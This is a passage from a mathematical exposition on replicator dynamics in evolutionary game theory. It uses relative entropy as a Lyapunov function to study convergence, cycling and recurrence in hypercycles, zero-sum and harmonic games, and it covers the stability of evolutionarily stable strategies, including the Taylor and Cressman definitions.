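If each strategy in the four-member hypercycle earns an additional μx_i, the imaginary pair of eigenvalues at the centre acquires the real part μ/4, so the centre is unstable for any positive μ, however small. Sigmund describes another family of payoffs that includes the four-member hypercycle and in which a periodic orbit appears around the centre. De Carvalho proved in 1984 that this orbit attracts almost every interior solution when the payoffs differ only slightly from the hypercycle's.

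Under other changes, the game stops being stable but solutions still converge. Suppose strategy 4 earns 2x_3 instead of x_3. The equilibrium moves to (2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 2/7). At a state that differs from it by (a, b, −a, −b), relative entropy from the new equilibrium changes at the rate ab. It rises when a and b have the same sign, so the game is no longer stable and H is no longer a Lyapunov function.

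A change of variables used by Bratus and colleagues repairs the proof. Give strategy 3 double weight and rescale, so that the new shares are

v = (x_1, x_2, 2x_3, x_4) / (1 + x_3).

These shares follow the original hypercycle, except that the motion is faster by the factor 1 + x_3. The relative entropy from the centre to v therefore never rises, and the earlier argument shows that v converges to the centre. The same method works for any positive rates, so every four-member hypercycle of this kind converges to its interior equilibrium. The proof uses relative entropy in the new variables, which differs from relative entropy in the population shares.

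### When equilibria form a continuum

In the hypercycle, M is a single state. In some other stable games, M is a line segment of equilibria, and LaSalle's principle shows only that the solution approaches the segment. The solution might keep drifting back and forth beside the segment without converging to any one equilibrium. Limit sets are connected, which rules out such drifting when rest points are isolated but not when they form a segment, because a segment is also connected.

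The simplest example is a game with a duplicate strategy, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 3, l = 2 and two identical copies of Rock, whose shares are r_1 and r_2. Moving people from one copy to the other changes nobody's payoff, so the game isn't strictly stable. In every equilibrium, a third of the population uses Paper, a third uses Scissors, and the remaining third splits in any proportion between the two copies of Rock.

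Choose the equilibrium x* = (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3), with the two copies of Rock listed first. Payoffs depend only on the total share of Rock, so

dH/dt = −½[(r_1 + r_2 − 1/3)² + (x_P − 1/3)² + (x_S − 1/3)²].

This is zero exactly at the equilibria, so E is the segment of equilibria. These are all rest points, so M is the same segment.

Both copies of Rock always earn the same, so they grow or shrink at the same percentage rate and the ratio r_1/r_2 never changes. A population that starts at (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) always has twice as many users of the first copy as of the second, so it converges to (2/9, 1/9, 1/3, 1/3). Relative entropy from x* falls only from 0.260 to 0.020, because the population converges to an equilibrium other than x*. Relative entropy from (2/9, 1/9, 1/3, 1/3) starts at 0.2405 and falls to zero.

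This suggests a general argument that needs no fixed ratio and instead uses a separate function for each equilibrium p, the relative entropy H_p from p. If the limit set of a solution contains a GNSS p, then the solution converges to p.

To prove this, take times t_k going to infinity at which the states x(t_k) converge to p. Strategies absent at the start stay absent, so p puts no weight on them, and H_p is finite along the whole solution. H_p is continuous near p and zero at p, so H_p(x(t_k)) tends to zero. Since p is a GNSS, H_p never rises along the solution, so it tends to zero as t goes to infinity. By Pinsker's inequality, the solution then converges to p.

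The choice of H_p depends on the solution, and p usually isn't known in advance, but the proof doesn't require knowing it. The proof first uses one equilibrium to show that every limit point is an equilibrium, then picks any limit point p and uses H_p. In a stable game the second step always works, because every equilibrium is a GNSS. The coordination game has no GNSS, so the method doesn't work there.

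### Concave potential games

In a game with a concave potential f, the first step always works. The earlier bound f(x*) − f(x) ≤ (x* − x)'F(x) shows that if the right-hand side is zero, f is as large at x as at x*, so x also maximises f and is a Nash equilibrium. E therefore contains only equilibria, and every interior solution converges to a single equilibrium.

In the earlier example, drivers cross two rivers, each by a north or south bridge. If the two bridges over each river are alike and delays strictly increase with traffic, every bridge carries half the traffic at equilibrium. The two routes that stay on one side (north-north and south-south) then each have share c, and the two that change sides each have share ½ − c, where c can take any value from zero to one half.

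Which of these equilibria the population reaches depends on where it starts. Together, the two routes that stay on one side use each bridge once, and so do the two that change sides. The sum of payoffs is therefore always the same for both pairs. It follows from the replicator equation that the ratio

(x_NN x_SS) / (x_NS x_SN)

never changes. If 40% of drivers start on north-north, 10% on south-south, 30% on north-south and 20% on south-north, the ratio is 2/3. At equilibrium it must equal c²/(½ − c)², which gives c ≈ 0.225. So 22.5% of drivers end up on each route that stays on one side and 27.5% on each route that changes sides.

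In the traffic game and in the game with two copies of Rock, the population converges to the equilibrium from which its initial relative entropy is smallest. In both games, all equilibrium mixtures earn the same payoff as each other at every state. So if p is the limit of a solution and q is another equilibrium, H_p and H_q fall at the same rate along that solution. H_p falls to zero and H_q falls only to the positive number H_q(p), so H_p must have been smaller at the start.

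In *Dynamic Power Allocation Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channels*, Mertikopoulos, Belmega and colleagues (2010) encountered the same difficulty in a wireless communication problem. Several users each divide a fixed transmitting power among base stations that operate on separate frequencies. At each station, other users' signals act as noise. The game has a potential that is concave (convex under the paper's sign convention) and depends only on the total power received at each station. With three users and four stations, there are twelve amounts of power to choose. Fixing the three power budgets and the four totals generally leaves five independent directions in which the potential doesn't change.

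An earlier proof that the equilibrium is unique did not account for these directions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that the equilibrium is still unique with probability one if the strengths of the connections are random. Equilibria then lie on low-dimensional faces, and the potential is not constant in any direction along such a face.

In their model, each user shifts power between stations according to a replicator equation, in which a station's payoff is the marginal gain from additional power there. The convergence theorem shows that every interior solution converges to a single equilibrium, "and not merely to the Nash set of the game", even in the exceptional cases with many equilibria. Relative entropy is again the Lyapunov function, now with one term for each user.

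One such exceptional case has two users with equal power budgets, two identical stations, and equally strong connections. Any allocation that gives both stations the same total power is an equilibrium. If p is the share of its power that a user sends to the first station, the odds p/(1 − p) always change by the same factor for both users, because they face the same payoffs. If one user starts with 80% of its power at the first station and the other with 60%, they end at about 62% and 38%.

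### Stable games without convergence

A solution in a stable game may have no equilibrium among its limit points. In that case no p is suitable, and H can level off while the population keeps moving.

In this example, standard Rock-Paper-Scissors has a fourth strategy, T, which earns −1 − x_T. The other strategies earn zero against T. The derivative test gives z'DF(x)z = −z_T², so the game is stable but neither strictly stable nor null stable. Relative entropy from the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) falls at the rate x_T(1 + x_T), which is zero exactly where T is absent, so E is the whole face without T. This face is invariant, so M = E.

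LaSalle's principle shows that T dies out but does not determine what happens to the other three strategies. Their shares relative to each other move along the same closed loops as in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. If T starts with 10% of the population, H falls by log(10/9), or about 0.105, in total. Unless the other three strategies start equally common, the population circulates forever.

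## Zero-sum games, where relative entropy stays constant

If a null stable game has an interior equilibrium x*, relative entropy from x* never changes. The payoff advantage of x* at any state x is

(x* − x)'F(x) = (x* − x)'F(x*) = 0.

The first equality follows from applying null stability to x* and x, and the second holds because all strategies earn the same payoff at an interior equilibrium. So dH/dt = 0 at every interior state, and H is a constant of motion. The main examples are zero-sum games, played within one population or between two.

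LaSalle's principle still applies, but it shows only that a solution approaches a set it was in from the start. For a solution that starts with relative entropy H_0, let K be the set of states with H(x) ≤ H_0. Since dH/dt is zero throughout K, the set E is all of K. No solution enters or leaves K, so M is also all of K.

The interior equilibrium is Lyapunov stable because H never increases. But it attracts no other interior solution, because H is constant and would have to fall to zero. A nonconstant interior solution can't converge to any other point either. Constant H keeps the solution away from the boundary, so its limit p would also have to be an interior equilibrium. The relative entropy from p would then be constant too, and it could tend to zero only if the solution had started at p.

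### Closed loops

In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1, constant H means the product x_R x_P x_S is constant. The states with a given product form a closed curve around the centre. The curve contains no rest point, so the speed along it has a positive minimum, and the solution goes round the curve and returns to its starting state. Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the product is 0.018, and each strategy's share oscillates forever between 8.6% and 67.3%. A small loop around the centre takes about 10.9 units of time. Loops close to the edges take much longer because the population changes slowly near each corner.

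Matching Pennies gives the same picture for two populations. Let p and q be the shares that choose heads in the first population, which gains from a match, and in the second, which loses from it. Then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2)
dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 4p).

The sum of the two relative entropies from the equilibrium (½, ½) is −½ log[16 p(1 − p) q(1 − q)], so the product p(1 − p) q(1 − q) is constant. If 70% of the first population and 60% of the second start on heads, the product is 0.0504. The share p is largest or smallest when q = ½, where p(1 − p) = 0.2016. Both shares therefore oscillate between 28% and 72%.

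The motion resembles that of a spring without friction. Write u and v for the log odds log(p/(1 − p)) and log(q/(1 − q)). As a function of these variables, H is log cosh(u/2) + log cosh(v/2), and the equations become

du/dt = 4 ∂H/∂v, dv/dt = −4 ∂H/∂u.

This is the form of Hamilton's equations in mechanics, with 4H as the energy. *Hamiltonian of polymatrix zero-sum games* (2025) constructs an energy function of this kind for networks of players, with their strategies and accumulated payoffs corresponding to position and momentum.

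With four strategies in one population, solutions can still be closed loops, but for a different reason. Suppose the strategies form a ring and strategy i earns x_(i−1) − x_(i+1). Apart from a factor of two, this is the zero-sum part of the four-member hypercycle. The average payoff is zero, so strategy 1 grows at the rate x_4 − x_2 and strategy 3 at the opposite rate, x_2 − x_4. The product x_1x_3 is therefore constant, and so is x_2x_4. Because the tetrahedron of states is three-dimensional, fixing these two products confines a solution to a curve, and this curve is closed.

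The second constant exists because the game has a segment of equilibria, and relative entropy from each interior equilibrium stays constant along solutions. In a single population, a zero-sum game can have a unique interior equilibrium only if the number of strategies is odd, because antisymmetric matrices have even rank. With five strategies and a unique interior equilibrium, the population can move on a three-dimensional surface of constant H, and solutions need not be periodic.

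### Volume and recurrence

Even when solutions are not periodic, almost all of them return arbitrarily close to their starting states infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. By Poincaré's theorem, this holds whenever the motion preserves volume and solutions stay in a bounded region.

Volume has to be measured in suitable coordinates. Let y_i = log(x_i / x_n) for every strategy except the last, which moves the boundary of the simplex to infinity. The replicator equation becomes dy_i/dt = F_i(x) − F_n(x). The divergence of the right-hand side is the percentage rate at which a small volume of states expands. For linear payoffs within one population, it is

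Σ A_ii x_i − x'Ax,

the average payoff people would earn against their own strategy, minus the average payoff they actually earn. For Rock-Paper-Scissors this equals −(w − l)(x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R). Volumes shrink in the good version of the game, grow in the bad version and stay the same in the standard one.

Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, proved that the replicator dynamic for a single population preserves volume if and only if the game is zero-sum. Here, zero-sum means that the payoff matrix is antisymmetric, apart from any constant added to every strategy's payoff against a given opponent. Such constants don't affect the dynamic.

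To see why solutions return, let U be a small region in the set of states with H(x) ≤ c, which is bounded in the new coordinates. The solutions that start in U occupy regions of equal volume after 1, 2, 3, ... units of time. These regions all lie in the same bounded set, so two of them, at times j < k, must overlap. Tracing the overlap back by j units shows that some solutions starting in U are in U again after k − j units. Poincaré's theorem gives the stronger result that almost all solutions starting in U return to it infinitely many times.

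As Boone and Piliouras point out, relative entropy is needed only to keep solutions bounded, but volume preservation alone is not enough. If each population's payoffs depend only on the other populations, the divergence is zero whether or not the game is zero-sum. The dynamic therefore also preserves volume in Mismatching Pennies, the three-population game in which relative entropy can rise. Its solutions still approach the boundary, because they can escape to infinity in the new coordinates.

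Ethan Akin and Viktor Losert found the constants of motion for zero-sum games in 1984, but they did not prove recurrence. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato and colleagues found chaotic solutions numerically in a two-player version of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Georgios Piliouras and Jeff Shamma proved recurrence for two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium in 2014. Their theorem applies to almost every starting state, so it doesn't cover a single population. A single population can be treated as two populations that always have the same state, but the set of such pairs has zero volume, so recurrence could fail for all of them. Boone and Piliouras proved recurrence for a single population. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) extended recurrence to networks of players in which payoffs add up to zero only after rescaling.

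Recurrence also rules out a better Lyapunov function. If a continuous function decreased along a recurrent solution, the solution could not return arbitrarily close to its starting state, where the function was higher. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) likewise concludes that recurrent motion does not optimise any continuous function.

These results depend on the equilibrium being interior. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth strategy, Fork, to Rock-Paper-Scissors. Fork loses 10 to each of the others, which gain 10. The game is zero-sum and therefore null stable, but its only equilibrium, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), is on the boundary, and H falls at the rate 10x_F. Fork dies out, as strategy T did in the earlier four-strategy example, and the other three strategies keep cycling unless they start equally common.

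In general, when a zero-sum game within one population has no interior equilibrium, every strategy that no equilibrium uses dies out along each interior solution. The remaining strategies may converge or circulate.

### Time averages

Although the state doesn't converge, its average over time does, provided that payoffs are linear and the interior equilibrium is unique. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of the ratio x_i/x_j changes at the rate F_i(x) − F_j(x). Integrate this from 0 to T and divide by T. Since payoffs are linear, the average of the payoffs is the payoff at the average state x̄, so

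F_i(x̄) − F_j(x̄) = (1/T) [log(x_i/x_j) at time T − log(x_i/x_j) at time 0].

Because H is constant, every share stays above a positive bound, so the logarithms are bounded and the right-hand side tends to zero. All strategies therefore earn the same payoff at any limit point of x̄. Any such limit point is also in the interior, because the shares in x̄ have the same lower bound as those along the solution. It must then be the equilibrium x*, so x̄ converges to x*.

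If Matching Pennies starts with 70% and 60% on heads, this calculation shows that each average is within 0.47/T of one half. After 100 units of time the error is less than half a percentage point, while the shares still swing between 28% and 72%. Over one complete loop the right-hand side is exactly zero, so the average equals the equilibrium.

The proof uses constant H only to keep the shares away from zero. It therefore also applies to the five-member hypercycle, where the population never settles but each share eventually stays above a positive level, but not to bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, where shares come arbitrarily close to zero. With nonlinear payoffs, the average payoff over time generally differs from the payoff at the average state.

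In every game, the logarithm of x_i changes at the rate F_i(x) − x'F(x). Since x_i can't exceed one, the total amount by which strategy i out-earns the population average is at most log(1/x_i(0)) over any length of time. Learning theorists call the largest such amount regret, and they count bounded regret as success. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, observe that when players keep returning to where they started, "it is debatable if the players have learned anything at all".

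### Other dynamics converge in the same games

Solutions fail to converge because of the replicator dynamic as well as the game. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that solutions approach the set of Nash equilibria in every stable game, including null stable ones, under three other dynamics. In the best response dynamic, people switch to a strategy that is currently best. In the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, they switch to strategies that earn more than the average, and in the Smith dynamic, they switch to strategies that earn more than their current one.

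The Lyapunov functions for these dynamics measure how much people could gain by switching, not how far the population is from a chosen equilibrium. For the best response dynamic, the function is G(x), the highest payoff minus the average payoff. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that in a null stable game with continuously differentiable payoffs, dG/dt = −G at almost all times. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, G is 0.5 at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and falls to 0.025 within three units of time. Under the replicator dynamic, G keeps rising and falling as the population goes around its loop.

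Under imitation, a rare strategy spreads slowly even when it is the best one, whereas under the best response dynamic everyone who reconsiders switches to it at once. But letting people adopt rare strategies does not guarantee convergence. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a dynamic that has only Nash equilibria as rest points and always moves in a direction of higher payoffs, yet enters limit cycles in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. In this dynamic, the rate at which people adopt a strategy also depends on the payoff of the strategy it beats, which biases the motion outwards.

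### Restoring a strict decrease

A small change in payoffs can make relative entropy fall strictly under the replicator dynamic. Let strategy i earn F_i(x) − τ log x_i, where τ > 0 is a small constant. The extra term is a bonus that grows as the strategy becomes rarer. Let x^τ be the interior state at which all adjusted payoffs are equal. This state is also the rest point of the logit dynamic, in which people choose best responses with random errors. Hofbauer and Sandholm's results imply that every stable game with continuously differentiable payoffs has exactly one such state.

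Let H now be relative entropy from x^τ. Since the adjusted payoffs are equal at x^τ, subtracting them from the payoffs at x doesn't change the derivative identity, which becomes

dH/dt = (x − x^τ)'(F(x) − F(x^τ)) − τ Σ (x_i − x^τ_i)(log x_i − log x^τ_i).

The first term is never positive in a stable game, and it is zero in a null stable one. The sum in the second term equals H(x) + R(x), where R(x) = Σ x_i log(x_i / x^τ_i) is relative entropy with its arguments reversed. Since R is never negative,

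dH/dt ≤ −τ(H + R) ≤ −τH.

H therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−τt), and every interior solution converges to x^τ.

The adjusted equilibrium x^τ generally differs from x*, and a larger τ gives faster convergence to a less accurate answer. The two equilibria coincide by symmetry in Matching Pennies and standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, but they differ in a game where the first population earns 3 for a match on heads, 1 for a match on tails and −1 otherwise, and the second population earns the negative of these payoffs. At x*, a third of each population chooses heads. At x^τ, the shares choosing heads in the first and second populations are 34.6% and 32.3% for τ = 0.1, and 46.6% and 31.1% for τ = 1. H is guaranteed to fall to a hundredth of its initial value within 46 time units for τ = 0.1 and within 4.6 for τ = 1.

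Julien Perolat and colleagues, who used this kind of regularisation in 2021 for zero-sum games with hidden information, removed the error by repeating the procedure. Let the bonus be −τ log(x_i / r_i), where r is a reference state. Find the adjusted equilibrium z, use z as the next reference state, and continue. Let H* be relative entropy from the true equilibrium x*. Multiplying the condition that the adjusted payoffs are equal at z by x*_i − z_i and adding up gives

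(x* − z)'F(z) = τ [H*(r) − H*(z) − Σ z_i log(z_i / r_i)].

The left-hand side is never negative in a stable game, so H*(z) is smaller than H*(r) unless z = r. If z = r, the bonus is zero at z, and z is a true equilibrium. In the example with τ = 1 and half of each population as the first reference state, H* falls from 0.113 to 0.037 after one step and to 0.014 after two.

Mutation has a similar effect. If people also switch to a random strategy at the rate μ, the equation for x_i gains the term μ(1/n − x_i). This is the same as giving strategy i a bonus of μ/(n x_i), which again favours rare strategies. In a null stable game, relative entropy from the new rest point x^μ changes at the rate

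dH/dt = −(μ/n) Σ (x_i − x^μ_i)² / (x_i x^μ_i),

which is negative everywhere else in the interior. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors the rest point is still the centre, and near it H shrinks at the rate 2μ.

### Feedback control of a penalty-kick game

*Feedback Linearization for Replicator Dynamics* (Faisal, 2025) simulates the replicator dynamic for a zero-sum game between a striker and a goalkeeper, who each choose left, centre or right. The striker's payoff is the probability of a goal, which is zero if both choose the same direction and otherwise ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. At equilibrium, the striker chooses left, centre and right with probabilities 0.503, 0.422 and 0.075, the goalkeeper with probabilities 0.416, 0.276 and 0.308, and the probability of a goal is 0.436. The simulated solutions oscillate around this equilibrium.

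The derivative of relative entropy is zero at every interior state, whereas Faisal concludes only that it is approximately zero near equilibrium. A striker who plays the equilibrium mixture scores with probability 0.436 whatever the goalkeeper does, and a goalkeeper who plays the equilibrium mixture concedes with the same probability whatever the striker does. The two payoff advantages in dH/dt therefore cancel exactly.

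The proposed control adds a term to each equation that cancels the replicator dynamic and replaces it with

dx_i/dt = −k_i (x_i − x*_i),

and likewise for the goalkeeper. Faisal allows any positive constants k_i, but the probabilities add up to one at all times only if each player's three constants are equal. With equal constants, each player moves in a straight line to equilibrium. Faisal switches from relative entropy to squared distance because the proof with relative entropy appears to fail. With equal constants it works, since the striker's part of H changes at the rate −k Σ (x_i − x*_i)² / x_i.

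The control guarantees convergence, but it requires knowing x* and the payoffs in advance and being able to set both players' strategies directly. The bonus −τ log x_i does not require knowing the equilibrium and leaves the replicator dynamic in place.

### Harmonic games

Relative entropy can be constant in games that are neither zero-sum nor stable. Consider several populations, or several players using mixed strategies. Let F^k be the payoffs of player k and x_k that player's strategy. A game is harmonic if there are positive weights m_k and an interior state q such that

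Σ m_k (x_k − q_k)'F^k(x) = 0 for every state x.

By the derivative identity, the left-hand side is the rate of change of Σ m_k H_k, where H_k is the relative entropy from q_k to x_k. This weighted sum therefore stays constant along each solution, and q is a Nash equilibrium.

Ozan Candogan and colleagues introduced harmonic games in 2011 with a different definition, which requires the players' gains from all individual deviations to add up to zero at every combination of pure strategies. They proved that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, much as a payoff matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. Later work added weights to the definition, and Legacci and colleagues proved that the weighted version is equivalent to the equation above. They also showed that every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic. A zero-sum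 game in which each player has a strict best strategy is not harmonic.

One example is a siege. An army that attacks loses 3 if the fortress is defended and gains 2 if it isn't, and an army that stays away gets nothing. A defended fortress gains 1 if the army attacks and loses 1 if it doesn't, while an undefended fortress loses 4 if attacked and nothing otherwise. The two sides' payoffs don't add up to a constant. At equilibrium the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5. H_1 + H_2 is not constant, but 6H_1 + 5H_2 is.

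This game becomes equivalent to a zero-sum game if one rescales the payoffs, but with three players harmonic games can behave differently from stable ones. Suppose each of three players chooses heads or tails. If the number of tails is even, players 1 and 2 each earn 1 and player 3 loses 2. If it is odd, all these payoffs change sign. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. The advantage of heads over tails is then 8bc for player 1, 8ac for player 2 and −16ab for player 3. Since

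a(8bc) + b(8ac) + c(−16ab) = 0,

the game is harmonic, and the sum of the relative entropies from the centre is constant. All players are indifferent whenever at least two of a, b and c are zero. The equilibria therefore include three line segments that cross at the centre, and no others lie in the interior. The set isn't convex, so the game can't be stable.

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A geometric decomposition of finite games*, proved recurrence under the replicator dynamic for harmonic games in which all strategies have equal weight. They showed that these are exactly the finite games in which the dynamic preserves volume in the Shahshahani metric. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* extended the recurrence result to all harmonic games and to a wider family of learning dynamics. The proof uses the constant of motion and the fact that, in every harmonic game, these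 dynamics preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoffs.

The three-player game shows why these theorems cover almost every solution rather than all of them. If players 1 and 2 start by playing heads 70% of the time and player 3 starts at 50%, then a and b remain equal and c keeps decreasing. Because relative entropy is constant, (¼ − a²)²(¼ − c²) stays at 0.011025. The solution converges to the equilibrium where players 1 and 2 play heads half the time and player 3 plays heads 22.9% of the time. But if a and b differ slightly at the start, the solution doesn't converge.

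In discrete time, algorithms that anticipate the next payoff can converge in harmonic games. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves exponentially fast convergence under a mild condition.

Random shocks to payoffs, by contrast, push the players outwards. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, add noise to the players' accumulated payoffs. As a function of these payoffs, relative entropy is convex, so shocks in opposite directions don't cancel and on average raise it. In Matching Pennies with independent shocks of variance σ² per unit of time to the accumulated payoff of each strategy, expected relative entropy rises at the rate

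σ² [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)],

or σ²/2 at the equilibrium itself. In every harmonic game, the expected value of the weighted sum tends to infinity, however weak the noise, as long as it affects every direction of payoffs. The players leave any closed region inside the state space within a finite expected time. Once outside, they may return, but the expected time until they do is infinite.

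## Local stability, and stable equilibria that relative entropy misses

Most of the convergence proofs so far require the equilibrium mixture to earn at least the average payoff at every state. Many equilibria don't meet this condition but still attract nearby solutions. In the coordination game where strategy 1 earns x_1 and strategy 2 earns 2x_2, neither corner is a GNSS, but each attracts nearby solutions.

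### Relative entropy near an ESS

An ESS x* earns more than the average at every other state in some neighbourhood. H is finite close to x*, because every strategy that x* uses is still present there, and by the derivative identity it falls at every nearby state other than x*. Every ESS is therefore asymptotically stable by Lyapunov's theorem. The same argument works in the interior and on the boundary, since H is zero only at x*.

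Pinsker's inequality turns this into an estimate of the basin of attraction. Suppose the ESS inequality holds at every state whose total deviation Σ |x_i − x*_i| is less than r. A solution that starts with H below r²/2 can never reach the edge of this region, so it converges to x*. For the corner of the coordination game where everyone uses strategy 1, the inequality holds when x_1 > 2/3, so r = 2/3. The estimate then guarantees convergence if at least about 80% of the population starts on strategy 1, whereas the true threshold is 2/3.

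Taylor and Jonker's 1978 proof used linearisation, so it needed a slightly stronger condition, a regular ESS. At a regular ESS, every unused strategy earns strictly less than the strategies in use, and z'DF(x*)z is negative for every nonzero change z among the strategies in use. Sandholm gives a game that shows the difference between an ESS and a regular ESS. Strategy 1 always earns 1 and strategy 2 earns x_1 − ε, with ε ≥ 0. The corner where everyone uses strategy 1 is an ESS for every such ε. If ε is positive, the ESS is regular and the share of strategy 2 eventually shrinks exponentially at the rate ε. If ε is zero, both strategies earn 1 at the corner and the linear approximation has a zero eigenvalue, so linearisation cannot determine whether the corner is stable. But H still falls, at the rate x_2², and the share of strategy 2 shrinks like 1/t.

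### How far the attraction extends

In a game with a payoff matrix, an interior ESS attracts the whole interior, because its payoff advantage grows with the square of the distance along any line from x*. An ESS on the boundary may attract only part of the interior. At the state x* + sz, its payoff advantage is

−s z'Ax* − s² z'Az.

The first term is zero at an interior equilibrium, but here it is positive in any direction that brings in strategies earning less than those in use. When s is small, it outweighs the second term, whatever the sign of z'Az. When s is larger, the second term can outweigh the first. For the coordination corner, with s as the share of strategy 2, the advantage is s − 3s², which is positive only for 0 < s < 1/3.

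With nonlinear payoffs, even an interior ESS may attract only nearby solutions. Suppose strategy 1, used by a share x_1 of the population, earns −(x_1 − ¼)(x_1 − ½)(x_1 − ¾), and strategy 2 always earns zero. The states x_1 = ¼ and x_1 = ¾ are both ESSs. Every solution that starts with 0 < x_1 < ½ converges to the first, and every solution that starts with ½ < x_1 < 1 converges to the second.

### Does falling relative entropy characterise an ESS?

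Harper's paper comparing selection with Bayesian inference states that x* is an interior ESS if and only if H is a local Lyapunov function. This is false if a Lyapunov function only has to be non-increasing, because in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors H is constant along trajectories but the centre is not an ESS. Harper's proof uses the strict inequality dH/dt < 0, which excludes this case.

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, state the equivalence for the product of the x_i^(x*_i), which rises when H falls. They require a strict Lyapunov function but allow its time derivative to be zero at any rest point. This condition is also slightly too weak. In the game with two copies of Rock, H falls everywhere except at a segment of rest points, none of which is an ESS. More simply, if all strategies always earn the same payoff, every state is a rest point and H meets the condition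 trivially.

The correct condition is that H decreases at every nearby state other than x*. By the derivative identity, this is the ESS inequality in different notation. The equivalence also holds for states on the boundary, so the word "interior" is unnecessary.

The theorem characterises the equilibria whose local stability can be proved using H. It does not determine whether an equilibrium can be stable when H sometimes rises nearby.

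### Taylor and Cressman ESS

The ESS inequality can be extended to several interacting populations in more than one way. The payoff advantage of the equilibrium mixture within population p is (x*_p − x_p)'F_p(x). Peter Taylor's 1979 definition requires the sum of these advantages to be positive at every nearby state other than x*. Ross Cressman's definition requires only that at least one of them be positive at each such state. Sandholm calls the two conditions Taylor ESS and Cressman ESS.

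The summed relative entropy H_1 + ... + H_p falls at a rate equal to the sum of the advantages, so it is guaranteed to fall near an equilibrium only if that equilibrium is a Taylor ESS. Near a Cressman ESS, at least one population's relative entropy is falling at any moment, but the others may be rising faster, in which case the sum rises.

Cressman's condition is natural for a different model, in which all members of a population play the same mixed strategy and a few mutants appear in each population. Sandholm reports Cressman's result that the condition guarantees stability for two populations of pure strategists with linear payoffs, but not for more than two.

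A variant of Mismatching Pennies, the three-population game in which everyone wants to differ from the next population, makes the failure visible. Let d_q be the amount by which the share of population q choosing heads exceeds one half. Add a crowding cost, so that each strategy's payoff falls by k times its share in its own population. The advantage of the equilibrium mixture in population 1 is then

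2d_1 d_2 + 2k d_1²,

and likewise around the ring. The products d_1 d_2, d_2 d_3 and d_3 d_1 can't all be negative, because multiplying them together gives a square. If no deviation is zero, at least one product is therefore positive, and so is the corresponding advantage. If some deviations are zero and others aren't, some population with a nonzero deviation comes just before one with a zero deviation, and its advantage is 2k d_q². The centre is therefore a Cressman ESS for every k > 0, however small.

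The linear approximation at the centre has a pair of eigenvalues with real part (1 − 2k)/4, so the centre is unstable whenever k is less than one half. With k = ¼ and shares of 70%, 30% and 50% on heads, the second population's relative entropy falls at a rate of 0.02 while the first's rises at 0.06. The sum of the three advantages is positive at every state except the centre if and only if k is greater than one half. Taylor's condition therefore gives the correct boundary between stability and instability in this game.

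### Weights on the populations

Like the derivative test for stable games, Taylor's condition depends on the units of payoff. Sandholm points out that doubling the payoffs in one population leaves the Nash equilibria and the Cressman ESSs unchanged but can create or destroy a Taylor ESS. Weighting the populations removes this dependence. If some positive weights r_p make the weighted sum of the advantages positive at every nearby state other than x*, then Σ_p r_pH_p is a strict local Lyapunov function and x* is asymptotically stable.

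For example, let two populations choose between heads and tails, and let a and b be the amounts by which their shares of heads exceed one half. Suppose heads earns 4b − a more than tails in the first population and −a − b more in the second. The equilibrium mixtures then earn a² − 4ab and b² + ab more than the current mixtures. The sum of these advantages, a² − 3ab + b², is negative when a = b ≠ 0, so the centre, a = b = 0, isn't a Taylor ESS. With weight 4 on the second population, the mixed terms cancel and the sum becomes a² + 4b². At a = b = 0.1, H_1 + H_2 rises at a rate of 0.01, while H_1 + 4H_2 falls at a rate of 0.05. Since payoffs are linear, the weighted formula holds throughout the interior, so H_1 + 4H_2 falls everywhere except at the centre, and every interior solution converges to the centre. Any weight between about 1.5 and 10.5 on the second population also works.

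A positive weighted sum has at least one positive term, so such an equilibrium is a Cressman ESS. Cressman proved in 1996 that, for two populations with linear payoffs, suitable weights exist at every interior Cressman ESS. This converse fails for three populations, because suitable weights would imply stability, and the centre of the crowded Mismatching Pennies is a Cressman ESS that is unstable when k is small.

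If payoffs in each population depend only on the other populations, every ESS is pure, whatever the weights. Suppose one population mixes at equilibrium, and only that population shifts, towards another of its best strategies. Its payoffs don't change, so the new mixture earns as much as the old one and its advantage is zero. The other populations haven't moved, so their advantages are also zero, and the original state isn't an ESS of either kind.

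In *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024), Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues compare three definitions of an evolutionarily stable strategy for two populations. The first requires the equilibrium mixture to have the advantage in both populations, the second (Taylor's) in total, and the third (Cressman's) in at least one population. They use H_1 + H_2 as the Lyapunov function for the first two definitions and H_1 + rH_2 for mixed equilibria under the third. They argue that pure equilibria under the third definition can be unstable, contrary to Cressman's theorem, and conclude that the first definition is the most reliable.

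Dubey and colleagues' counterexamples fail because the states they use aren't Nash equilibria. In one of them, the second population would earn 1 instead of 2/3 by switching to its other strategy. If only that population deviates slightly, the first population's advantage is zero because it hasn't moved, and the second's is negative, so the state fails Cressman's condition. Dubey and colleagues checked only deviations in which the first population moves too. They made the same omission in their example of an unstable state that supposedly meets the summed condition. The sum there is zero when only the second population deviates.

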